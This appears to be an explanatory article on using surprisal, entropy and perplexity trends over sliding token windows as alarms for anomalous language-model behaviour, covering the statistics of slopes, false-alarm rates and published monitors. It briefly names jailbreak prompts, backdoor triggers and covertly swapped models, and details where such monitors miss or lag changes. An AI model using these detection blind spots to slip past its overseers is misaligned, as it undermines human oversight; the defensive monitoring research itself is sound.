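# Entropy and surprisal trends as signals of anomalous language-model behaviour

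## What do surprisal, entropy and perplexity measure?

A language model is a program that computes, at each position in a text, the probability of every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A chatbot writes its replies by drawing tokens from these probabilities one at a time. The same probabilities show how improbable each token in a text was and how widely the model had spread its probability across the vocabulary before that token. These numbers form a series when listed in order of position.

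People who run or audit language models want to use that series to look for signs that something has gone wrong. Some methods use a level statistic, such as the average over a whole text, which ignores order. Others use a trend statistic, which describes how the numbers change with token position. A common choice is the slope of a straight line fitted over a window (a run of consecutive tokens). Whether such a trend reliably signals abnormal behaviour depends a good deal on what the numbers measure. The two main measures, surprisal and entropy, are easy to confuse.

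### Definitions, with a vocabulary of four tokens

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a four-token vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These four probabilities are the next-token distribution.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. For the token x_t at position t,

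S_t = −ln p_t(x_t)

The unit is the nat for the natural logarithm and the bit for base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The next word's surprisal is 0.82 nats if the word is "all", 1.11 if it is "the", 1.90 if it is "your" and 2.53 if it is "that".

Entropy is the surprisal to expect before the token is known. It is an average over every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by probability:

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) ln p_t(v)

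The entropy here is 1.21 nats. The maximum for four tokens is 1.39 nats, when all are equally likely, so this distribution is fairly flat. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces surprisal and entropy to Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, and perplexity, a related measure for whole texts, to 1977 work by Jelinek and colleagues.

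Log-perplexity is the mean surprisal over N tokens, (1/N) Σ_t S_t, and perplexity is its exponential. Suppose, unrealistically, that the same four-token distribution applied at four consecutive positions, and that the tokens there were "all", "the", "all" and "that". Their mean surprisal is 1.32 nats, which gives a perplexity of 3.74. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it chose uniformly among ten tokens.

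Entropy depends only on the context, while surprisal also depends on which token comes next, so one can be high when the other is low. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.17 nats, but the surprisal is 4.61 nats if one of the rare tokens occurs. A misprint in a stock phrase produces this pattern. If all four tokens have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is about eight times higher, at 1.39 nats, but whichever token occurs has a surprisal of only 1.39 nats. An open-ended question produces something like this.

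Research on human reading treats entropy and surprisal as separate predictors. *Do Cantonese-Adapted Language Models Better Predict Cantonese Reading?* (2026) describes entropy as uncertainty before the reader meets a word and surprisal as the prediction error for that word. It also cites earlier findings that entropy helps predict reading times even after accounting for surprisal. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) combines the two into one score, because a model can give a token a moderately high probability while spreading the rest of its probability widely.

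Comparing surprisal with entropy makes sense only if both refer to the same token. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) distinguishes between the entropy of the distribution from which a token came and the entropy of the prediction that follows it, which is the next entry in the series. The term "token entropy" can also be misleading. In *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026), it means the entropy of the word counts within a finished text, which measures how varied the vocabulary is and involves no prediction.

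### When a model scores its own text

If a model samples each token from exactly the same distribution p_t that is later used to score it, token v occurs with probability p_t(v) and has surprisal −ln p_t(v). The expected surprisal is then the sum of p_t(v) × (−ln p_t(v)) over the vocabulary, which is the formula for the entropy H_t. This equality holds at every step, whatever the context.

Expected surprisal can differ from entropy when text is sampled from one distribution and scored with another. Chat systems often adjust the sampling distribution with a setting called temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, Jurafsky and Martin's four probabilities become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. If the model samples from these but the scorer still uses the original distribution,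 expected surprisal drops to 1.02 nats, while the entropy of the original distribution stays at 1.21. At temperature 10, the text is more random than the scorer's distribution implies, and expected surprisal rises to 1.55. Always picking the most likely token gives a surprisal of 0.82. These gaps result from how tokens are chosen, so they don't show that anything is wrong with the model.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) extended the equality from single steps to whole texts in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. Their asymptotic equipartition result applies to text that a model has generated. As the text grows, the probability that its log-perplexity differs from the average of its step-by-step entropies by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero. In the proof, each difference S_t − H_t has an expected value of zero given everything before it, so differences at separate positions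 are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of the average difference therefore falls in proportion to 1/N, provided that no token that can occur has a vanishingly small probability. With the four-token distribution at every step, the typical gap would be about 0.05 nats after 100 tokens and 0.02 after 1,000.

The theorem holds even when the text is not statistically uniform, so entropy may rise or fall throughout a text, and log-perplexity will follow it. Equipartition is therefore no reason to expect either quantity to stay flat in a healthy model. It also means that, for text sampled at temperature 1, a slope fitted to surprisal estimates the same trend as a slope fitted to entropy, but with more noise.

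For example, a toy model from the same paper has a vocabulary of two tokens, and each new token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. The entropy is 0.33 nats (0.47 bits, the unit that Mudireddy and colleagues use) at every step of every string.

| String | Log-perplexity in nats (bits) | Entropy in nats (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The same token throughout | 0.11 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.47) |
| About one switch in ten tokens | 0.33 (0.47) | 0.33 (0.47) |
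| Fair coin flips | 1.20 (1.74) | 0.33 (0.47) |
| A switch at every step | 2.30 (3.3) | 0.33 (0.47) |

Only strings that switch tokens at about one step in ten are typical of this model. The unbroken run of one token is the most probable string, but it is atypical because its log-perplexity is too low. Entropy cannot distinguish these strings. If a text began typically and then switched tokens at every step from halfway on, its surprisal would jump but its entropy would stay the same.

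Mudireddy and colleagues checked the result on texts of up to 10,240 tokens generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In the runs they plotted, log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy even where the longest texts had become repetitive or ungrammatical, so close agreement between the two measures doesn't show that a text is good. They also tested Llama on text it hadn't generated. Log-perplexity was several standard deviations above the model's entropy for a magazine article and a ChatGPT answer, but below it for passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, apparently because the model had memorised them.

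Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) found a much smaller effect for human writing in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*. They scored 32-token blocks from books and scientific documents with four base models, which are trained only to predict text. Mean surprisal exceeded mean entropy by between 0 and 4 per cent, whether the model had seen sixteen tokens of context or a hundred kilobytes. This is probably compatible with the finding from Mudireddy and colleagues. A standard deviation is tiny over thousands of tokens, so a gap of several standard deviations can still be modest. Mudireddy and colleagues also kept only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, plus the actual token when it fell outside them, which tends to reduce entropy more than surprisal. And an average over more than a thousand passages can hide a lot of variation between them. The small average difference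 on ordinary prose doesn't show whether surprisal minus entropy works as a detector.

### Which text, and which model does the scoring

A model can compute surprisal and entropy for both a user's prompt and its own output, but expected surprisal equals entropy only for the output, because the model samples that text itself. In a prompt, surprisal reflects the user's choice of words, so its average need not equal the model's entropy. Results for one kind of text therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other without testing.

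The scorer can also be a second model, and research on text generators often uses GPT-2 or its larger version to compute perplexity. The score then measures how well the text fits the second model's training data, and a fault in the model under study can affect it only by changing the words. A low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the text is normal. According to *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), GPT-2 gives real web text a perplexity of 25.4, highly repetitive text a far lower one, and near-noise a far higher one. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) exploits this with a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. The output is meaningless and identical every time, yet its perplexity of 19.6 is comparable to that of the best diffusion language models, a class of text generators that do not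 write strictly from left to right.

Perplexity is an average per token, so models that split text into tokens differently are hard to compare, as Jurafsky and Martin warn. Even with the same scorer, perplexity also depends on how much text precedes each token. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* scores one test set in two ways with the same GPT-2 model. Cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens gives a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping the blocks, so that nearly every token has at least 512 tokens before it, gives 16.44, a difference of 0.17 nats per token.

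### What access each measure needs

Calculating entropy requires the full next-token distribution, which in practice means running the model oneself. Software for running models can return this distribution for both the prompt and the output, and NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* documents a separate setting for each. Company APIs return less. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an API that returned the log-probability of each output token and of up to five of the most likely alternatives. These values give the exact surprisal of the output but only upper and lower bounds on the entropy, and they don't include the surprisal of the prompt.

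The range of possible entropies can be wide. Suppose an interface revealed only the top two probabilities in the earlier example, 0.44 and 0.33. The entropy would be 1.07 nats if the remaining 0.23 belonged to a single token, but 3.77 nats if it were spread evenly over the rest of a realistic vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Revealing more probabilities narrows the range, especially when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens.

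Many services don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, supplied them, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each position. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them. Without log-probabilities, the remaining option is to score the visible text with a second model. Even when log-probabilities are available, they can vary for the same input. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and got values that fluctuated around an average, because other users' requests and differences between machines affect the arithmetic. A baseline, the range of values that counts as normal, has to allow for this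 variation.

### What counts as an anomaly, and how to grade a detector

The evidence on these signals concerns five rather different problems:

- unusual input, such as text in a language or format far from what the model or detector was built on;
- jailbreak prompts, which people write to get a response that the model's training taught it to refuse;
- wrong reasoning, where a model writes out its steps and reaches a false answer;
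- backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present;
- a changed model, where the provider alters the model, its standing instructions or the software beneath it while users assume that all is as before.

Chauvin and colleagues give a real example of the last. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with modified instructions. In the other four, the model can stay the same across texts, and the detector has to separate one kind of text from another.

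Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose five normal texts have mean surprisals of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.3 nats, and four anomalous texts have 2.5, 3.1, 3.4 and 3.8. The anomalous text scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Chauvin and colleagues' test for changed models, which uses the log-probabilities of a single output token, averaged an AUROC of 0.915 across 290 altered versions of five small models.

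An AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working alarm needs a single one. At a threshold of 3.2 nats, the alarm catches two of the four anomalous texts and goes off for one of the five normal ones, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 2.45 nats catches all four anomalies but raises the false positive rate to 60 per cent. False positives are a bigger problem when anomalies are rare. If 10 conversations in 10,000 are anomalous, the 3.2-nat threshold would flag about 5 of them and about 2,000 normal ones.

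## How is a trend over a sliding window computed, and how noisy is it?

To compute a sliding-window trend, a program fits a straight line to the most recent w surprisals or entropies in a text, say the last 50, and records the line's slope. It then moves the window forward and fits again, raising an alarm when the slope is steeper than a set threshold. The slope doesn't depend on the average level of the values, so the user needn't know what level is normal for each kind of text. For example, if a poem averages one nat more per token than a contract, that difference alone gives neither text a slope.

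### The slope and its rank-based relatives

The least-squares slope is

b = Σ (t − t̄)(S_t − S̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t is the position in the window, S_t is the surprisal there, and the bars mark averages over the window. Take five tokens with surprisals of 2, 3, 2, 4 and 4 nats. The mean position is 3 and the mean surprisal is also 3. The positions differ from their mean by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the surprisals from theirs by −1, 0, −1, 1 and 1. Multiplying the pairs and adding gives 5, the squared position differences add up to 10, and the slope is 0.5 nats per token.

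The formula is a weighted sum of the surprisals. Tokens at the two ends of the window get the largest weights and the middle token gets a weight of zero, so a single odd token affects the trend more the closer it is to either end.

Rank statistics limit that influence by using only the order of the values. Kendall's tau takes every pair of tokens in the window, counts the pairs in which the later token has the higher surprisal, subtracts the pairs in which it has the lower one, and divides by the total number of pairs. In the example, 7 of the 10 pairs rise, 1 falls and 2 tie, so tau is 0.6. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between position and the rank of the surprisal, here 0.79. Both are unitless and range from −1 to 1, so they measure how consistently surprisal rises but not by how much. The Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points, also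 limits the influence of extreme values but is measured in nats per token. It is again 0.5 here.

If the last surprisal were 19 nats instead of 4, the least-squares slope would jump from 0.5 to 3.5, while tau would rise only from 0.6 to 0.7. *Measuring tropical rainforest resilience under non-Gaussian disturbances* (2023) reports the same problem in simulations testing for signs that a forest is close to collapse. Jumps in the noise distorted both the linear and the Theil–Sen slope, and only Kendall's tau consistently detected the real declines. Before a further correction, tau still gave false alarms in about 10 per cent of cases. Tau also ignores the size of changes because it uses only ranks, so it will barely change if the anomaly consists of a few extremely improbable tokens.

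### Slopes of tokens and slopes of averages

People often smooth a noisy series before looking for a trend. A monitoring page might plot the log-perplexity of the last 50 tokens, updated at every token, and someone might then fit a line to the curve. This differs from fitting a line to the 50 surprisals themselves, and the result is much easier to misread.

In 1927, the statistician Eugen Slutsky showed that sums of random numbers over a sliding window can look like trends. *The Meaning of Slutsky* (Mahon and Davies, 2009) describes how he took random numbers from a government lottery and replaced each with the sum of itself and the nine before it. The sums rose and fell in smooth waves, and one stretch closely matched an index of British business cycles from 1855 to 1877. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten numbers, so a chance run of high draws raises many sums in a row.

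Neighbouring 50-token averages share 49 tokens, so they have a correlation of 0.98 even if the surprisals are pure noise. If someone fits a line to 50 consecutive averages and treats them as independent, the true standard error of the slope is about 3.2 times the calculated one, and a test meant to have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a rate of about 54 per cent.

Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, found the same effect with rank statistics. They simulated a harvested population under constant conditions, computed the variance in a moving window, and measured its trend with tau. Longer windows produced more extreme values of tau from the same data. A tau at the 90th percentile for a window covering 5 per cent of the series was only at the 60th percentile for a window covering half of it. The usual formula for the variance of tau underestimated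 the spread when successive windows overlapped heavily, but worked well when the window moved by nearly half its length or more at each step. Because such large steps delay detection, they recommend a modified test that corrects the variance for serial correlation. *Overlapping window tests for correlation and trend* (2026) offers a more general theory of how overlap affects the variance of such tests.

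Fitting a line directly to token surprisals avoids this problem, because each token enters the fit once. But successive windows still share most of their tokens, so their slopes are correlated. For independent noise and 50-token windows, slopes computed one token apart have a correlation of 0.94, so ten alarms at successive positions are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### The standard error for independent tokens

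How large a slope does chance produce? Suppose that the surprisals have no trend, are independent of one another and have standard deviation σ. Each contributes to the slope with weight (t − t̄)/Σ(t − t̄)², so the variance of the slope is σ²/Σ(t − t̄)². For positions 1 to w, the sum of squares is w(w² − 1)/12, which gives

standard error = σ × √(12 / (w(w² − 1)))

If σ is 1.5 nats, the standard error of the slope is about 0.0147 nats per token for a 50-token window and 0.0018 for a 200-token window. These figures are illustrative, since the value of σ is assumed and not measured from a model. Quadrupling the window length cuts the standard error by a factor of eight because the window has more points and they span a wider range.

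The slope is a change per token, so even a small standard error can amount to a large change across the window. Over 50 tokens, one standard error corresponds to a line that rises by 0.72 nats from end to end. In a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a rise is significant only if it reaches about 1.4 nats, a fourfold increase in perplexity, so short windows can detect only large trends.

One extreme token can look like a trend. If the last token of a 50-token window is 15 nats above the mean, perhaps because it is a stray character from another script, it adds about 0.035 to the slope, or 2.4 standard errors. As the window moves on, this contribution shrinks to zero at mid-window and reaches −0.035 just before the token drops out, so one stray character can set off an upward alarm and later a downward one. If the program estimates σ from the same 50 tokens, the outlier inflates the estimate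 and its contribution drops to about 1.4 standard errors, but a real trend in the window also becomes harder to detect. The same token adds at most 0.04 to tau, about 0.4 of its standard error.

### When neighbouring tokens are correlated

Surprisals in real text are unlikely to be independent, since a difficult passage may keep them high for dozens of tokens. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, warns that serial correlation produces false trends that look convincing. The slope is still right on average, but the usual formula greatly understates its uncertainty.

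In *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression* (2003), a study of river flows, Matalas and Sankarasubramanian give the factor by which correlation between values multiplies the variance of the slope. If each value depends directly only on the one before, and neighbours have a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.78 for 50 values and approaches 1.3/0.7, or 1.86, for long series. The standard error therefore rises by 34 per cent at w = 50 and by about 36 per cent in long windows. A 50-token test that ignored this correlation, with a nominal false positive rate of 5 per cent, would have an actual rate of about 14 per cent.

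Correlation inflates the standard error more when it fades slowly. Matalas and Sankarasubramanian also tabulate a long-memory process whose neighbouring values have the same correlation of 0.3. Its standard error is about 1.6 times that for independent values with a window of 50 values, 2.2 times with 300 and 2.7 times with 1,000. At 1,000 values, a 5 per cent test that assumes independence would give a false alarm nearly half the time. Longer windows still reduce the noise, but by much less than the formula for independent values predicts.

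It isn't clear which pattern of correlation surprisal follows. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) reports that correlations in text written by GPT-2 decay as a power of distance, more slowly than in natural text. That study measured the texts and not their surprisals, so it is only a reason for caution. Correlation between neighbouring surprisals could be negative, since the first fragment of a rare name is often surprising and the rest are easy to predict. A correlation of −0.3 would lower the standard error by about 27 per cent in a long window. For text sampled at temperature 1, differences between surprisal and entropy are uncorrelated from one position to the next, so any correlation in surprisal has to come through the entropy. The entropy series is probably less noisy but more correlated, and each series needs its own estimate.

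One remedy is prewhitening, which subtracts from each value the previous value times the correlation between consecutive values. This fully corrects the standard error if each value depends directly only on the one before it. For the long-memory process with 1,000 values, Matalas and Sankarasubramanian find that prewhitening leaves the standard error at about twice what it would be for independent values. Prewhitening also doesn't make a trend easier to find, because it shrinks the slope along with the noise. The ratio between them is the same as it would be with the original values and the correct standard error.

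### What a sudden change does to the slope

Many of the changes that a monitor might look for would be abrupt. A backdoor trigger appears, or a provider swaps the model between two messages. Suppose that mean surprisal jumps by D nats and stays at the new level. Once m tokens from after the jump have entered the window, the expected slope is

6Dm(w − m) / (w(w² − 1))

If surprisal jumps by D and stays at the new level, the slope fitted over a window of w tokens rises from zero to a peak of about 1.5D/w when the jump is in the middle of the window. It returns to zero when the last of the old tokens has left, because surprisal is then flat, though still just as abnormal. A slope alarm can therefore detect the jump only while it is inside the window, and a later reading of zero doesn't mean that behaviour has returned to normal.

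The table gives the average response to a jump of 1 nat and to a steady drift of 0.001 nats per token. It again assumes independent tokens with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats.

| Window (tokens) | Standard error of slope (nats per token) | Peak after 1-nat jump (standard errors) | Tokens from jump to peak | Response to steady drift (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0147 | 2.0 | 25 | 0.07 |
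| 100 | 0.0052 | 2.9 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.0018 | 4.1 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 0.00065 | 5.8 | 200 | 1.5 |

Longer windows are better at finding both kinds of change, but they add a delay that can't be read from the column of peaks alone. After a 1-nat jump, the 200-token slope passes two standard errors in about 29 tokens, hardly later than the 50-token slope. It passes three standard errors after about 49 tokens, a level the 50-token slope never reaches on average. The short window is quicker for a large jump. At 3 nats, it passes two standard errors after about 5 tokens, compared with about 9 for the long window. The long window also has to fill before it gives a reading, so it gives none for a 150-token reply.

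Slow drifts take far more text to detect. According to Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, whether a linear trend in environmental data can be detected depends on its size, the length of the record, and the variability and autocorrelation of the noise. By the formula for independent tokens, the window must be about 480 tokens long before a drift of 0.001 nats per token reaches two standard errors.

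No single window length suits every change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the estimated error of deployed models, not token surprisals, but the same trade-off applies. Shorter windows did better on abrupt changes and longer ones on gradual changes, and the final monitor uses a length of 60.

For a jump in the middle of the window, a better statistic than the slope is the mean of the window's second half minus the mean of its first half. This difference averages D and has a standard error of 2σ/√w. In the illustration, that is 2.4 standard errors at w = 50 and 4.7 at w = 200, compared with 2.0 and 4.1 for the slope. The slope has about 87 per cent of the difference's signal-to-noise ratio at any window length, and would need a third more tokens to match it. For a steady drift, the slope is better, and the difference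 between halves has 87 per cent of its signal-to-noise ratio.

If the normal level is known, comparing the window's mean with it works better still. Once a 50-token window contained only tokens from after the jump, its mean would be 4.7 standard errors above the baseline and would stay there for as long as the new level lasted. The slope is less sensitive but doesn't need a baseline. That advantage is limited, because a switch from a contract to a poem inside the window produces the same hump as a switch of model.

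### The cost of testing again and again

A running monitor tests many windows, and each one raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a text of 2,000 tokens is cut into 40 non-overlapping windows of 50, each tested at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the windows are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. A monitor that tests the slope at every token covers those 40 windows and about 1,900 more, so the probability can only be higher.

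Keeping the false alarm rate for the whole text at 5 per cent would require a threshold of about 3.2 standard errors for the 40 separate windows. A 1-nat jump in the middle of one window would measure only 2.0 standard errors on average and would be caught about 12 per cent of the time. Cutting the same text into 10 windows of 200 tokens lowers the threshold to 2.8 and raises the chance of catching a jump in the middle of a window to about 90 per cent. These figures are illustrative and assume independent, roughly bell-shaped noise. Correlated tokens and outliers would make detection worse at both window lengths.

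It is safer to set the threshold from data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a monitor that tracks quality measures over windows of 10, 20 or 30 conversational turns. It runs the monitor over entire streams in which nothing changes, counts the share of streams with at least one alarm, and chooses the most sensitive threshold that keeps this share within the permitted rate. This accounts for repeated testing, overlapping windows, correlation and outliers without a formula for any of them. It works only if the calibration streams resemble the streams monitored later, including any trend with position that occurs in normal text.

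*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that scores 64-token windows, each overlapping the previous one by half, and calibrates each score against reference scores from a similar position in other texts. According to the paper, this corrects for coarse drift with position but doesn't make overlapping windows interchangeable, which a simple significance test would require.

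Calibration also needs plenty of uneventful data, which researchers tend to neglect. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) argued that ecology researchers had tested their warning signals mainly on systems already known to be approaching a collapse, and so had largely overlooked false positives. The same could easily happen with language models, since jailbreaks and failed answers are more interesting to collect than thousands of ordinary conversations.

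### Has anyone tested the slope as an alarm?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the slope of log-perplexity over a sliding window can detect changes in a model's behaviour. The closest studies measure the level instead of the slope, compute a trend for a different purpose, or use "entropy" for something other than next-token predictions.

The best test of an alarm that monitors token probabilities during generation comes from De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They had three open models of seven or eight billion parameters answer 3,630 prompts ten times each, and looked for replies that got stuck in a loop until they reached the token limit. Their monitors included the mean entropy and mean surprisal of a sliding window, with an alarm when either fell too low, because models become very confident once they are looping. They set each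 threshold so that about 5 per cent of healthy replies would raise an alarm.

Both monitors had AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.997 when judged on whole replies, but the median first alarm came between about 350 and 960 tokens after the loop had begun. On one of the models, Apertus, 11 per cent of the first alarms from mean entropy came before the loop, compared with 25 per cent for alarms placed at random. These timings depend partly on convention, since De Negri and colleagues date a loop from its first token, before any repetition is visible. They explain the delay by arguing that confidence rises only when tokens start to repeat an earlier cycle. If they are right, a slope of the same numbers, which they didn't test, might react sooner after the onset than a mean does, but it couldn't give warning beforehand either.

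*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) presents another monitor, which estimates a model's accuracy on each type of task from 17 summaries of the entropies and log-probabilities in its answers, including the mean, maximum, sum and several percentiles. None of the 17 depends on the order of the tokens, so the monitor doesn't use a trend.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether fifteen features could help predict if two small models would solve mathematics problems. The features summarise how entropy, surprisal and a model's internal states develop over the first 512 tokens of its reasoning. Simple facts about the question, such as its difficulty rating and length, gave an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the features raised it to 0.85. The 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The study used a single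 window at the start of each answer, and neither model changed during the test.

*EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also studies wrong answers to mathematics problems, uses a crude trend statistic. One part of its score counts the positions where entropy is higher than it was w tokens earlier by more than a set amount. Each comparison is equivalent to a slope through two points and ignores the tokens between them. For a steady drift in independent noise, a single comparison has about a third of the signal-to-noise ratio of a least-squares slope over 50 tokens, although counting many comparisons recovers some of the loss.

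Other studies follow entropy or perplexity over a sequence but answer different questions. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) looks for a sustained shift in entropy within a user's prompt. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tests whether uncertainty about the final answer falls at every reasoning step. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) includes a perplexity trend among 62 features for recognising machine-written text. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks the perplexity gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences across saved versions of a model from its training, rather than along a text, so the model itself changes over the series. The researchers looked for change points in that gap with CUSUM, which adds up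 deviations from a baseline, and with other methods.

The most similar proposal, in Fadli's (2025) *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, raises an alert for "value drift" when entropy changes by more than 0.001 nats from one step to the next. This entropy measures how a model's replies are spread across five categories of behaviour, and it is estimated from 50 sampled replies to a prompt. With so few samples, the noise is far larger than the threshold. If all 50 replies fall into one category, the entropy is zero. If one of them falls into another category, the entropy is 0.098 nats, nearly a hundred times the threshold. An unchanged model could therefore trigger the alert at almost every step.

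## What trend appears when nothing is wrong?

Besides a standard error, a slope alarm needs the slope to expect when nothing is wrong. This can't be assumed to be zero, because surprisal and entropy change with position even in ordinary text. Human prose usually becomes easier for a model to predict as it goes on, while the entropy of a model's own writing can fall or rise, depending on the model and how it picks its tokens. The null hypothesis must therefore be the slope of normal text at the same point.

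### Why later tokens are usually easier to predict

The first word of a document could be almost anything. A hundred words in, the language and subject are clear, and many of the names that will come up have already appeared. Information theory makes this precise. If X is the next token, A the n tokens before it and B the token before those, then

H(X | A, B) ≤ H(X | A)

where each side is an average over texts. A particular extra token can make the next one harder to guess, but on average more context can't raise the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) adds a hypothesis about the rate, which is that entropy falls as a power of the context length towards a fixed floor.

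The inequality concerns the amount of context. It applies to position only if every part of a document is equally hard to predict from the same amount of context, and real documents often open and close with stock phrases. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) describes a dataset that avoids this problem by rotating each text by a random amount, so that openings and endings can fall anywhere. The slope of mean surprisal at position i then reflects how much the tokens about i places back help the prediction. A downward slope in such data is a good sign because it means the model is using its context.

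*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that mean surprisal falls with position, as expected, roughly as a power law. The trend depends on the data as well as the model. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found a power law plus a constant for language and for video frames, but not for images, where the loss is largest at the first pixels and near the centre.

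*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) followed the curve much further by scoring tens of thousands of texts with four open models. On web pages, mean surprisal was still falling at around 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, and in three of the four models mean entropy closely matched mean surprisal at long range. Surprisal also kept falling on Wikipedia articles, but it levelled off on poems. As context grew, more tokens had an entropy close to zero, which accounted for about half of the fall in mean entropy. The rest came from a slow decline in the entropy of all the other tokens.

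A power-law decline is steep at first and almost flat later. Suppose that mean surprisal at token t is 3 + 4/√t nats, so that it falls from 7 nats at the first token to 3.6 at the 50th and 3.1 at the 1,000th. These numbers are invented to illustrate a realistic shape. The expected slope over the first 50 tokens is then −0.033 nats per token, which is 2.3 standard errors below zero if tokens are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. A test for a nonzero slope at the 5 per cent level would flag about 60 per cent of ordinary texts. For a 50-token window that starts after token 1,000, the expected slope is only −0.00006, and the same test would flag close to the intended 5 per cent.

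### When the model writes the text

A model's own output may not follow the same trend as human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and programs, and had them write the rest, up to 1,024 tokens. Mean surprisal on the human continuations was flat or fell slightly with position, while the entropy of the models' own continuations rose.

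*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported this drift in GPT-2. The usual explanation is that errors build up. Sampling occasionally picks a rare token, the model continues from a context unlike its training data, its entropy jumps, and further odd tokens become more likely. Cao and colleagues found that large models drifted about as fast as small ones on prose, though large models did better on code. The model hasn't changed and nobody has attacked it, so this rise would be a false alarm for a monitor meant to detect either. One could still argue that something is wrong, because the text gets worse as entropy rises.

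Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found mostly the opposite trend. They measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model has at a typical step. The distribution after "So long and thanks for", whose entropy is 1.21 nats, has a branching factor of 3.4.

To estimate it, Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs for each prompt at temperature 1. At each step they kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90 per cent of the probability, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. They averaged the exact entropies for short outputs and used mean surprisal for long ones, relying on the equipartition result of Mudireddy and colleagues. They then averaged over the 50 outputs and took the exponential. With so few samples, the estimate tends to be too low because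 it misses rare paths where entropy is high. As with perplexity, the values are directly comparable only between models with the same tokenizer.

The branching factor usually fell as the output grew longer, whether the task was a multiple-choice exam, a news article or a prompt of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor rose sharply at the switch and then generally fell again, both in base models and in aligned models, which are further trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Models therefore seem to narrow their range of likely next tokens simply by conditioning on their own growing text.

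Alignment has a separate and larger effect on the level of entropy. Base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their aligned versions. At the start of an output, the gap could be as wide as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one, or 2.5 and 0.2 nats of entropy. An average that starts at 0.2 nats can hardly fall any further, so a normal slope measured on a base model can't be used as a baseline for its aligned version.

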